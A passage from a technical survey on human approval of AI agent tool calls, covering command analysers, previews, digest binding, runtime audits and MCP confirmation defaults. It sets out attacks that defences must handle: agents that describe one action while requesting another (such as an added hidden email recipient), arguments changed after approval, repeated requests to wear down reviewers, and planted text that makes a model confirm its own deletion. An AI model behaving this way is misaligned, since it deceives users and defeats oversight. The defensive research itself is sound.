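An analyser of this kind finds only what its rules cover. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tests whether pattern rules would block a set of harmful database operations. The stronger of its two rule sets stopped 6 of 12 mass deletions. It stopped none of the three cases in which a clean-up meant for the staging database, a copy used for testing, ran against the live one, because nothing in the form of that deletion is suspicious. The same people wrote the rules and the harmful operations in the same week, so the rules may do worse on operations written by others.

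*Caruca* (2025) contrasts ShellCheck, which looks for common bugs in the text of a script, with Shseer, which analyzes what the script would do to the file system. Shseer needs a complete specification of every command in the script. Someone can write one for a standard command such as `cp`, but a program the agent has just compiled has none.

### Opening the script behind the command

A reviewer can learn almost nothing from `python3 deploy.py` until the host opens `deploy.py`. Weng's analyser reads the file and applies the same checks to its contents. It clears a script only if the script stays within a limited set of operations. If the script starts other programs, uses the network or builds new code as it runs, the analyser reports either the danger or an unknown effect. It also reports an unknown effect when it can't find the file.

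The prototype also tracks where files came from. If the agent downloads a file and later runs it, the card describes the second step as running code from the network. A script that the agent wrote while the analyser was active keeps its earlier verdict, which avoids a prompt.

This aid suits `npm run analyze`, the threat that players missed most in Wauters's browser game, because the card would show the stored script instead of only its name. It needs to show the relevant lines, since few people will read 300 lines to find one upload.

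The analyser can't read compiled programs. Scripts also call other scripts and load outside libraries. Weng's prototype accepts the output of a build tool without checking every third-party component that went into it. A script can change after the host has read it, so an approval has to cover the script's contents as well as the command.

### What "uninspectable" costs

When the analyser can neither clear a command nor identify a specific danger, it marks the command "uninspectable" and asks the user. If it stayed quiet, the command would run without a warning, which is called a silent pass. Weng measured how often each outcome occurs on two public collections. The first is 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or move data off a machine. The second is 28,798 examples of normal use from tldr-pages.

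| Outcome | Abuses (1,330) | Normal commands (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% (405) | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% (792) | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% (133) | 4.1% |

The prototype therefore flagged 90.0% of the abuses and passed the rest silently. But two thirds of the flagged abuses got only the "uninspectable" mark, which was even more common among normal commands. The mark is accurate, but it isn't evidence of danger, and people who see it on nearly nine in ten normal commands will soon stop reading it. Warnings that named a danger were more than three times as common among the abuses as among normal commands. A card should make the two kinds of warning look different, so that people don't learn to ignore the informative one along with the frequent one.

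The analyser lets a command through if it finds nothing wrong and the tool is on its list of trusted tools. Most of the uninspectable marks arise because the tool is not on the list, which was the only reason for the mark on 83.4% of the normal commands. All 133 silent passes went through tools that were on the list. A longer list therefore means fewer prompts but more silent passes. Weng argues that an analyser that only reads commands can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

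Of the 133 silent passes, 85 were writes to scratch folders such as `/tmp`, 19 were writes to project files that would do harm only when a later step used them, and 8 were basic operations such as creating a folder. The other 21 were clearer gaps, such as text editors that can start other programs. Silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0% when Weng added a check for writes outside the project, widened the check for password reading and made the analyser inspect nested shell commands.

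Neither percentage predicts what would happen in a developer's normal working day. The normal commands come from 6,503 tools, many of them rare, while a typical developer uses a few dozen, so a short list of those few dozen could remove many prompts. The list of abuses is also a catalogue and doesn't indicate how often an agent would attempt any of them.

The prototype also relied on intercepting every action the agent takes. Weng did not build that part, and an action that bypassed the analyser would not be checked. The evaluation had no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether people understand the warnings or refuse harmful commands more often because of them. The prototype had no silent passes on 22 hostile commands that Weng had collected. An earlier version also had none on its own examples but let common abuses through, which is a good reason to test an analyser on commands that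 somebody else collected.

### Previewing the result

A preview avoids some of the guesswork by trying the command, or part of it, before the real run.

| Preview | What it adds to the card | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run, a mode in which the tool lists what it would do | The tool's own list of planned changes | Anything its author left out of that mode |
| Count of matching rows | The size of a database change | Which rows they are, and changes in other tables |
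| File diff from a trial run | Files added, deleted or altered | Files read and data sent out |
| Trial run in a database transaction | Row changes, including those made by the database's own rules | Effects outside the database |

A file diff usually comes from running the command on an overlay, a layer that captures changes and leaves the real files untouched. *NaSh* (2025) proposes a short summary of everything the command added, deleted or modified. ShellVis shows the changes line by line as someone writes a script. In one example, a script should move photos into folders named by year. The folders don't exist yet, so the `mv` command renames each photo to the year instead, and photos from the same year overwrite each other. The command looks right, and only the trial run reveals the mistake. All seven people who tried ShellVis found it helpful, but they were writing scripts, not approving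 an agent's calls.

A diff shows changes to files, so it can miss a data leak. Wu and colleagues describe a dependency-checking script that reads a file of passwords and then tries to contact outside addresses. The script changes no files, so its diff is empty. Their system, Caper, therefore also records attempted connections and reads of sensitive files. It reduces a median of 62.5 KB of raw records to a 0.9 KB report, perhaps 150 words, which is short enough for a card.

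The evaluation of Caper used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command but different code behind the command. A language model decided whether to allow each command.

| What the approving model saw besides the conversation and the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 18 of 102 | 63 of 102 |
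| Effects predicted by a model | 4 of 102 | 63 of 102 |
| Effects observed in a trial run | 8 of 102 | 1 of 102 |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations, but they left the model so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless twins. A language model's explanation of a command on the card is a prediction of this kind. It may be useful where no trial run is possible, but it needs to be labeled as a prediction. The approver here was a model, so the size of the benefit for human reviewers is unknown.

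Without any approval step, 73 of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. Even the model that saw only the conversation and the command prevented most of this harm, but it also blocked 63 harmless twins. The command checker *CARE* (2026), which applies rules about syntax and file paths and passes unclear cases to a language model, blocked only 2 of the twins, but 71 dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

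### When the real run differs from the preview

The simplest cause is delay, since rows arrive and files change while the reviewer reads the card. Caper avoids this for local files by running the command only once, as a trial. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result, and otherwise it restores the earlier state.

The trial environment may also affect what the command does. Caper switches off outside network access, because no one can take back data once it has been sent. A script that needs a download may then fail before it reaches the part that does damage. A program's behavior can also depend on the date, on chance or on the machine, and a hostile program could detect the trial and do no damage until the real run.

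The usual way to preview a database statement is to run it inside a transaction, look at the result and roll it back. Whether this is safe depends on the database and the statement. Kaya and colleagues tried it with a command that removes a whole table. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB made the removal permanent despite the rollback, so a preview on those two would have destroyed the table before anyone saw the card. Rolling back an ordinary row deletion worked on all four.

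A trigger is code inside the database that runs when data changes, and it can add effects that don't appear in the SQL. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran database tasks in which triggers added a write, removed a row or altered a value. A rule that checked the SQL text accepted all 27 of these runs. Their system, EffectMatch, compared the changes inside the open transaction with those the application had approved, and it rejected all 27. The runs cover only three tasks, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how reliable it is.

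Some triggers wait until the end of a transaction, so EffectMatch forces them to run early enough to be seen. A rollback can't undo a request already sent to another service, and it may leave gaps in the counters that number new records. EffectMatch also locks the tables it watches until it commits or rolls back. This is tolerable for an automatic check, but if a person takes half a minute to review the card, other users may have to wait that long. It is better to roll back first, show the results, and run the statement again after approval.

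### One SQL deletion, step by step

Return to the company whose user asked for old records to be cleared out, and suppose that the agent has only `execute_sql`. It sends this query:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE inactive = true`

Syntax-aware display makes `DELETE` stand out and puts the single condition on its own line. A careful reviewer who asked for old records may notice that the query contains no date, but the condition is easy to accept.

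The analyser then adds "Deletes rows from `customers`". The query has a condition, so a rule that warns about deletions without one doesn't apply, and the analyser can't detect that the condition is wrong.

The query doesn't refer to a script, but the database's rules also affect what it deletes. The host can read the definition of the `orders` table and find that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. The card now includes "Also deletes these customers' orders", an effect that isn't stated in the SQL.

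Next comes a count, which finds that 1,312 of the 1,400 customers match. The reviewer had expected a few dozen. They refuse the call and tell the agent that "old" means customers who signed up before 2020, and the agent adds the missing condition:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE inactive = true AND created < '2020-01-01'`

The host runs each query in a transaction and rolls it back. With invented figures, the two previews might look like this:

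| Rows the query would delete | Without the date | With the date |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,312 | 47 |
| Their orders | 6,905 | 63 |
| Total | 8,217 | 110 |

The host has to account for which changes its database counts. According to SQLite's *Count The Number Of Rows Modified*, the ordinary counter leaves out changes made by triggers and by references between tables, so it would return 1,312 for the first query. A second SQLite counter includes the deletions that follow references, and the host can get 8,217 by reading it before and after the trial and taking the difference. In PostgreSQL, a trigger can prevent some deletions, so fewer rows may be deleted than match the condition.

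A statement can delete a plausible number of rows and still delete the wrong ones. PostgreSQL's `RETURNING` clause lists the rows a statement deletes, so the card can name a few of the 47 customers, ideally those with the largest or most recent orders. A reviewer who recognizes one of the names may catch a mistake that the total would not reveal.

After the reviewer approves, the host runs the query in a new transaction and checks the result before committing. If the query would now delete 52 customers instead of 47, the host rolls back and shows a new card.

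## Making the displayed, approved and executed call the same

In that example, the host checks that the deletion still matches the approved preview before committing it. The call and the display that the reviewer relies on need the same protection. Both problems arose in digital signatures and online payments long before they arose in AI agents.

### What signers and payers have to see

A digital signature is a value computed from a document and the signer's secret key. If anyone changes the document afterwards, the signature no longer matches. But the signer relies on a computer to display the document, and a faulty or compromised computer can show one text and sign another. The requirement that the displayed and signed texts be the same is called "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS.

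Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, point out that such a failure can wrongly make someone liable for a document or free them from liability. They regard signing on a general-purpose computer as untrustworthy in principle because it is so hard to check the machine for tampering. Their remedy applies directly only to plain text in basic characters.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that signers never see the string of bits they sign, only one possible representation of it. An approval card likewise shows only one possible representation of a tool call. The important questions are which program produces that representation and whether two different calls can look the same.

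Estonia's electronic ID card produces sound signatures but doesn't display the document being signed. According to *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis on the system, people who sign through a web browser can't verify what they are signing. The service provider sends a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the document, and the card signs that. The signature matches only that document, but the signer has to trust the provider to have sent the digest of the right one.

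European payment law covers the display as well as the approval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee when an online payment needs strong customer authentication. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either makes it invalid. The bank may accept each code only once and must protect the displayed information against tampering from start to finish. The regulation calls this dynamic linking and leaves the technical method open, as the European Banking Authority has confirmed.

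For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the listed payees, so one approval can cover several actions if its limits are explicit.

The amount and the payee are most of what matters in a payment. A tool call such as `delete_records` has neither, and a tool call can have any number of destructive arguments. A host that copies the payment rule therefore has to link the approval to every argument.

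### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng adapts the signing requirement to agents and calls it Consent Integrity. It has four conditions, and an approval for `delete_records` could fail any of them.

| Condition | What it requires | How the approval could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | A trusted program builds the display from the action itself, not from the agent's account | The agent writes "Delete old records?" |
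| Faithfulness | The display includes the facts that matter for security, even if the action is encoded | The card comes from the call but leaves out `backup=false` |
| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the display, cover it or answer it | The question appears in a chat where the agent can also type "yes" |
| Binding to execution | No other action can run under the approval | The person approves `backup=true`, and the system runs `backup=false` |

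These conditions are harder to meet for agents than for document signing. An attacker may control the component that would normally produce the display. The action may also be a low-level command that a reviewer cannot judge until it is decoded.

No decoder can explain every action, so a real system can't fully meet the faithfulness condition. Weng therefore defines a weaker version that depends on the analyser in use. It aims for no silent passes, but the prototype missed that target.

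The prototype also binds each approval to a digest of the action. It rejected all three substitutions that Weng tried. This demonstrates the mechanism, but three attempts are too few to measure its reliability. Weng assumes the trusted path exists and does not build it.

### Agent Step-Up, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues built a more complete system, Agent Step-Up, in which the user approves calls on a phone. A gateway, a separate program on a machine the agent doesn't control, stands between the agent and its tools. A call that needs approval goes through seven steps:

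1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, with an explanation if it wants to add one.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in canonical form, a single standard way of writing it down.
3. The gateway computes a digest of the canonical call.
4. The gateway stores the call and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
5. The gateway builds the card from the canonical call and sends it straight to the user's phone.
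6. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that includes the digest.
7. The gateway checks the signature and, when the agent presents the identifier, runs the stored call once.

The canonical form is necessary because two programs may order or space the same call's arguments differently, and each version would otherwise have its own digest. The gateway also converts email addresses to lower case and writes file paths out in full. It rejects arguments that the tool's schema doesn't list, and allows at most one amount and one currency per call, so that a second figure can't obscure how much money moves.

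The canonical record contains the arguments, the tool's name, the kind of effect (such as "delete" or "pay"), all the targets, the user, the session, and when the request was made and when it expires. It doesn't contain the agent's explanation, which the card puts in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

In symbols, if C is the canonical record, the digest is h = SHA-256(C), where SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The phone then signs

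c = SHA-256(h, approval identifier, single-use random number, digest of any standing permission).

Each item in this second calculation has its own label. Without labels, the items "12" and "3" would join into the same text as "1" and "23", so one signature might be valid for two different approvals.

The phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device. The user unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. The part of the phone that signs the value doesn't display it, so the user relies on the gateway's web page to show the matching card. The Estonian ID card has a similar weakness.

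Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model. They proved that every call that runs under an approval is one the person approved. The proof depends on three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation; only the phone's owner can register its key; and the web page shows the card that belongs to the value being signed. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

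The gateway itself adds little delay. Its median response time for a call that needed approval was 3.5 milliseconds, excluding network time and the time the user takes to decide.

### What happens when `backup` changes

Suppose that the reviewer approves the deletion on condition that the tool saves a copy. Reduced to the tool and its arguments, the canonical record is:

`{"arguments":{"backup":true,"cascade":true,"filter":"inactive = true","table":"customers"},"tool":"delete_records"}`

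The agent then resubmits the call with `backup=false`. Only one word of the record has changed, but its SHA-256 digest is entirely different. The gateway compares it with the approved digest, reports a mismatch and does not run the call. Two records could in theory share a digest, but nobody is known to have found two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

An approval tied only to the tool's name would cover both calls, because both call `delete_records`. The next table compares four ways of tying the approval. In each row, the person has approved the call with `backup=true` once.

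| The approval is tied to | Would it cover `backup=false`? | Would it cover a call without a filter? | Would it cover a second run of the same call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The table and the filter | Yes | No | Yes |
| A digest of the whole call | No | No | Yes |
| A digest of the whole call, usable once | No | No | No |

The last column matters more for payments than for deletions because paying an invoice twice costs money, while repeating a deletion usually changes little.

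A digest detects changes only to what is in the record. If the call leaves out `backup` and the server's default changes from true to false after the approval, the call will have a different effect under the same digest. The host can prevent this by writing the default into the call before computing the digest. The digest also doesn't cover the state of the database, which is why the host in the SQL example had to compare the number of rows as well. If a command runs a script, the record has to include a digest of the script.

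Programs must write numbers the same way for their digests to match. Kodathala and colleagues tested an approval design from Microsoft that also uses a digest of the whole action, and rated it the strongest of the outside designs they tried. The design writes decimal numbers in the style of one programming language, so three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. A mismatch would cause the call to be refused rather than let a wrong call run, but people who see harmless calls refused may look for a way around the check.

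### How much binding and trusted cards helped

Kodathala and colleagues tested Agent Step-Up with programs that imitate reviewers, and later with language models, rather than with people. Their results can show whether a card contains the evidence a reviewer needs, but not how often a person would notice it.

Binding gave the clearest result. The researchers tried four attacks that take effect after approval: changing the arguments, reusing an old approval, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file path. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. A one-time code, like those generated by authenticator apps, also failed to prevent changed arguments, because it proves that the user was present but contains no information about the call.

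Binding doesn't protect a person who was misled before approving. To test the card, the researchers combined tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with planted instructions, into 609 pairs. In each pair, the agent requested the attacker's action but described the one the user wanted. When the simulated reviewer saw only the description, 54% of the attacks succeeded (95% interval 42% to 65%). With the trusted card, 3% succeeded (0% to 11%), and all of these were actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

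This simulated reviewer compares every detail of the card with what the task implies and never gets tired, so 3% is a best case. Another simulated reviewer believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included one. The trusted card made no difference for that reviewer, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation from the card lowered the success rate to 5%.

### What hiding the other arguments costs

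One version of the gateway displayed only the payee or recipient and the amount, as a bank's payment approval does. It still bound every argument, so any difference in results comes from what the reviewer could see. This test comes closest to measuring the harm caused by leaving arguments off an approval card.

When descriptions were truthful and the reviewer sometimes overlooked things, 20% of attacks succeeded if the card displayed only these two fields, compared with 6% if it displayed everything. The extra attacks succeeded because the card didn't show the subject or body of an email, or an additional recipient.

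The table covers the runs with false descriptions. For each type of task, it shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the reviewer who believes the agent's text when there is any.

| Tasks | Agent's description only | Payee and amount only | Full card with the agent's explanation | Full card without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 46% | 16% | 46% | 2% |
| Travel | 30% | 22% | 30% | 5% |
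| Banking | 67% | 16% | 67% | 1% |
| Slack messages | 80% | 21% | 80% | 20% |
| All | 54% | 18% | 54% | 5% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two cards without agent text, showing every argument reduced successful attacks from 18% to 5%. The difference was large even in banking, where a payee and an amount might seem enough. There was almost no difference for Slack messages, because most of the remaining attacks there were web requests that never produced a card.

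The full card helped the reviewer who checks every detail much less, reducing the attack success rate from 5% with the short card to 3%. This is likely because that reviewer never overlooks the recipient, which is enough to spot most of these attacks. A less careful reviewer may miss the recipient but still notice the problem in the other arguments.

All these sizes depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often a reviewer would miss something. For example, they assumed that 20% of changes to the name in an email address would go unnoticed, but only 5% of changes to a plainly different web host. The test also didn't isolate the effect of a hidden flag such as `backup=false`. Even a careful reviewer couldn't see that flag on a card that shows only payee and amount, so the effect could be larger for deletions than for payments.

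### Language models as reviewers

Some products already let a model approve calls, so it matters whether a better card helps models too. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode that uses classifiers to reduce the number of prompts.

Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine vendors the user's request and an approval request for one action. The test cases were 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. Every model improved, with individual refusal rates rising from 13–52% to 90–100%.

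In one example, the user wanted to email a report to their boss. The agent added a blind copy to an outside address and left it out of its description. All 15 models approved the call when shown the description, and all 15 refused it when shown the card, which named both recipients in its title. A more capable model has no advantage if the text it reads omits the only evidence.

The card helped least when the agent replaced the right value with a plausible wrong one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models still refused in 88% of these cases.

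They also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the trusted card, and none on the description alone. The researchers had replaced the text of messages with markers such as "report placeholder", and 88 of the 103 refusals were objections to sending a placeholder. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. But a real card that displays a draft or an oddly formatted attachment could cause similar objections, so anyone who uses a model as a reviewer should measure its refusals on their own calls.

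When the card also displayed the facts, the agent's explanation misled the trusting simulated reviewer but not the models. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. It is unknown whether people behave more like the models or the simulated reviewer.

### Repeated requests and the second device

An agent that can't change an approved call can keep requesting approval. With no limit on requests, this tactic succeeded every time against a simulated reviewer who makes occasional mistakes. Agent Step-Up allows one pending approval card per session and six calls a minute, and blocks the agent after three refusals. With these limits, 45% to 60% of attempts still succeeded.

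Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a reviewer misses a harmful request with probability 0.2 and the agent has three chances, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. A stricter limit would reduce this, but only to 0.2 with a single chance, and it would block honest agents more often.

The phone produced no measurable gain. Displaying the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a signature, gave the same results in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and reviewer, and in every AgentDojo test. The other three combinations differed only because the phone version offered a standing permission.

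The experiments couldn't have shown a benefit from approving calls on a phone, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but not the computer's display. A phone should help when malicious software may have taken over the computer, or when a company has to prove later what somebody approved. For many products, a trusted approval card on the same machine may be enough, if the agent can't draw on it or answer it.

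### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Most developers get their approval mechanism from a runtime, a software library that runs the agent and can pause it while a person decides. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of these runtimes and tested whether the arguments could change between approval and execution.

| Runtime | Does it run what the person approved? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, it rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
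| AutoGen, when approving code | Yes, it runs exactly the approved code |
| MCP's Python developer kit | Yes, the arguments stay on the server |
| Google ADK | Partly, because anyone who can write to its stored sessions can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | No, it runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
| Agno | No, for the same reason |
| Pydantic AI | No, it takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
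| CrewAI, when approving tool calls | No, later code can alter them, though the researchers rate this gap as minor |
| smolagents | It has no approval mechanism |
| OpenClaw | Partly, judging from its code, which the researchers read but did not run |

Running the right call doesn't guarantee the person saw it. When a server uses MCP to ask the user a question, the developer kit passes on whatever the server wrote. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went through after the user accepted. A sample card for Google's payment protocol had a milder version of this problem. It displayed the name a payee had chosen, but the approval was tied to the payee's identifier, so two payees could look the same.

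In five of the runtimes, an approval worked only once in normal use but could take effect again if someone restored an earlier saved state. The researchers could test seven mechanisms for limits on repeated requests, and none had any. In five runtimes, one model turn produced 20 pending approvals. The researchers concluded from the documentation and code that no runtime keeps a signed record that an outsider could verify.

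These behaviors are defaults, and a careful developer can fix many of them. The most important fix is to store the approved call where the agent can't change it, and to run that copy instead of whatever the agent sends afterwards. The tests used pinned versions, so later releases may behave differently, and they did not include Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt

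*GhostApproval*, which the security company Wiz published in July 2026, found that approval prompts in AI coding assistants could name a different file from the one the assistant wrote to. The vendors disagreed about who was responsible for the problem.

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw in their products critical or high in severity and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the vulnerability report but not yet released a fix when The Hacker News covered the flaw.

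Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability in Claude Code. It told Wiz that the case was "outside our threat model" because the user had chosen to trust the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. This argument has some merit, since a person who trusts a hostile folder is exposed in other ways too, and a coding tool can't protect them from everything in it. Weng notes that vendors who received an earlier report about forged approval descriptions also placed it outside their threat models.

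Wiz responds that the approval wasn't informed. In its test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the real file, but the approval prompt named only the harmless one, so the person who clicked "Allow" wasn't shown information the software already had.

Wiz has the stronger case about what the click approved, by the standard of Consent Integrity, because someone who approves an edit to one file has not approved an edit to another. Anthropic's separate argument about the trusted folder depends on whether users think trusting a folder also covers files elsewhere on the computer. If they did, there would be little reason to ask them about the edit.

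The practical gap is narrower than the dispute suggests. Anthropic said it had added a warning in early February, before Wiz's report, as routine hardening. According to ITPro, current versions of Claude Code work out the real destination. The disagreement has continued over Anthropic's Visual Studio Code extension. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report from November, relays a security researcher's claim that the extension still displays a misleading path and that Anthropic closed the researcher's report as informational.

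The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) describes planned EU rules under which a bank must quickly refund a payment the customer didn't authorise, unless it has good grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. A customer who falls for an investment scam gets no such refund. A similar distinction could be useful for agents. A vendor would be liable for a call that differed from its approval card, while a user who approved an accurate card would bear more of the loss. The planned rules don't cover tool calls, so for now this is only an analogy.

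## Choosing which calls need a person

Even an accurate approval card only helps if the host shows it before the call runs, so every host needs a way to decide which calls require a person's approval. If the host asks too rarely, destructive calls run unseen, but people who are asked too often become habituated and stop reading the cards.

### How often nobody has to approve

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues published a measurement of how often destructive calls in MCP software can run without anyone's approval. The approval prompt can come from the host, or from the server through the host.

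To measure the server side, the researchers sampled 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible code repositories in the official MCP registry. They took the 200 with the most stars and drew the other 800 at random from the rest. A program found 16,711 tools in the sample and flagged those that looked destructive. Two language models then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. This review identified 269 destructive tools. Because the program had missed most destructive tools, the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and added the missed ones to the estimate.

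| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person answers | 0.5% |

The main estimate, in the first two rows, is that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models' category for 58.

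The host side covers 25 applications and 16 developer kits, all open source. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does with an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another vendor traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each one. Seven applications prompt the user, one decides from the tool's labels, and one leaves the decision to a language model. The other 16 applications and all 16 developer kits have no approval step by default.

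Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. Among the pairs with applications, neither side enforces a person's approval by default in 60.7%, the host prompts the user in 31.9%, and the server prompts the user in only 2.9%. Whether a person is asked to approve a call therefore depends almost entirely on the host's default.

These figures count pairs, not calls, so an application with few users weighs as much as a popular one. The share falls to 47.5% when the researchers include seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor. They judged these seven from documentation. Users can also change the defaults.

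Part of the explanation is that servers and hosts each rely on the other to ask the user for confirmation. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". The protocol doesn't specify what a server should do if the host can't relay its question. In the sample, 168 tools ask the user by default before a destructive action, but 130 of them can run even when the host can't relay the question. Of these, 30 go ahead without confirmation and 100 accept a flag from the model in place of the user's answer.

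### Why the model's own flag is not approval

A confirmation adds protection only if it comes from someone other than the model that proposed the call. A model that has misread the task can set `confirm=true` on the wrong call, and planted text that causes it to delete something can also cause it to confirm the deletion.

More elaborate versions have the same weakness. Some servers return a preview with a code and run the action when the model repeats the call with that code. Others have a `dry_run` argument that is true by default, but the model can set it to false.

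A flag can still hinder some models. In the note-deletion test by Yao and colleagues, when the planted text didn't mention the flag, Mistral Small completed the unwanted deletion in only 17 of 35 attempts, while Qwen3.7-Flash completed it in 51 of 52. When the text named the flag, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded across all models.

A builder who controls both the host and the server can remove `confirm` from the schema the model sees and have the host add it after the person approves the call. The server must then reject calls from any other program, since that program could add the flag too.

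### What prompting by default would cost

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the program flagged but the reviewers judged harmless.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Harmless pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 32.5% |
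| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions helps little because few servers ask any. If every server were made to refuse, 71% of the destructive pairs would end in a refusal, mostly because the host can't relay the question, and users would lose the tool even when they wanted the action. This option looks perfect in the table because the table doesn't show that loss.

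Prompting for approval by default closes most of the gap, except for tools wrongly labeled as safe. Across all 41 hosts, the unapproved share rises to at least 10.6% when the estimate includes destructive tools the program missed.

The drawback is many more prompts about harmless tools. If a hundred harmless calls were spread evenly over these pairs, the number of prompts would rise from about 33 to 83. Actual counts depend on which tools people use, and the calculation leaves out tools that never looked dangerous.

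A label covers the whole tool, so a host that prompts for only some calls to `delete_records` needs rules that check the arguments.

### A rule for `delete_records`

A simple rule for this tool has two lines:

`if backup = true and rows_affected <= 100: run`

`otherwise: ask`

The row count isn't an argument, so the host has to get it from a preview that includes rows in linked tables. Here is how the rule would treat four calls with invented figures.

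| What the call deletes | Rows, including linked ones | Backup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inactive customers | 8,217 | No | Ask |
| Inactive customers who signed up before 2020 | 110 | Yes | Ask |
| Expired entries in a log | 60 | Yes | Run |
| The company's ten largest customers | 95 | Yes | Run |

The last result is a mistake, because the number of rows doesn't measure their value. The company can reduce this risk by limiting automatic approval to deletions from named tables, such as `temporary_logs`, and having a person review every deletion from `customers`.

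The rule can also fail when an agent splits its work. With 83 calls of up to 100 rows each, it could delete all 8,217 rows without triggering an approval prompt. This can happen without an attack, since many programs handle large jobs in batches. The host therefore needs a running total for the session or the day as well as a limit for each call.

`backup=true` only requests a copy. The backup may fail, leave out linked rows, or disappear when the next one replaces it. The host should ask a person to approve the deletion if it can't first confirm that a usable copy exists, if it can't get a reliable row count, or if `backup` is missing and its default is unknown.

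Rules like this suit tools with separate, well-defined arguments but are much weaker for a tool that runs commands. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that an application can check a command's arguments before it starts but cannot monitor what happens once another program takes over. For example, a rule that allows `python` with any arguments permits nearly any action.

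According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. When deciding which commands need a person, operating system limits on file and network access are a safer basis than rules about the command's text.

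### Progent: rules that follow the task

A rule that suits one task may be too loose for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules for each task and uses ordinary code to enforce them. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. A blocked call can end the run, go to the user, or return an error that lets the agent try something else.

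In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The permissions change as the agent works:

1. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. This widens the permissions and needs approval.
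3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model limits Slack messages to that recipient, which narrows the permissions and takes effect at once.
4. A planted instruction in another email tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing `send_email`, the proposal again needs approval.

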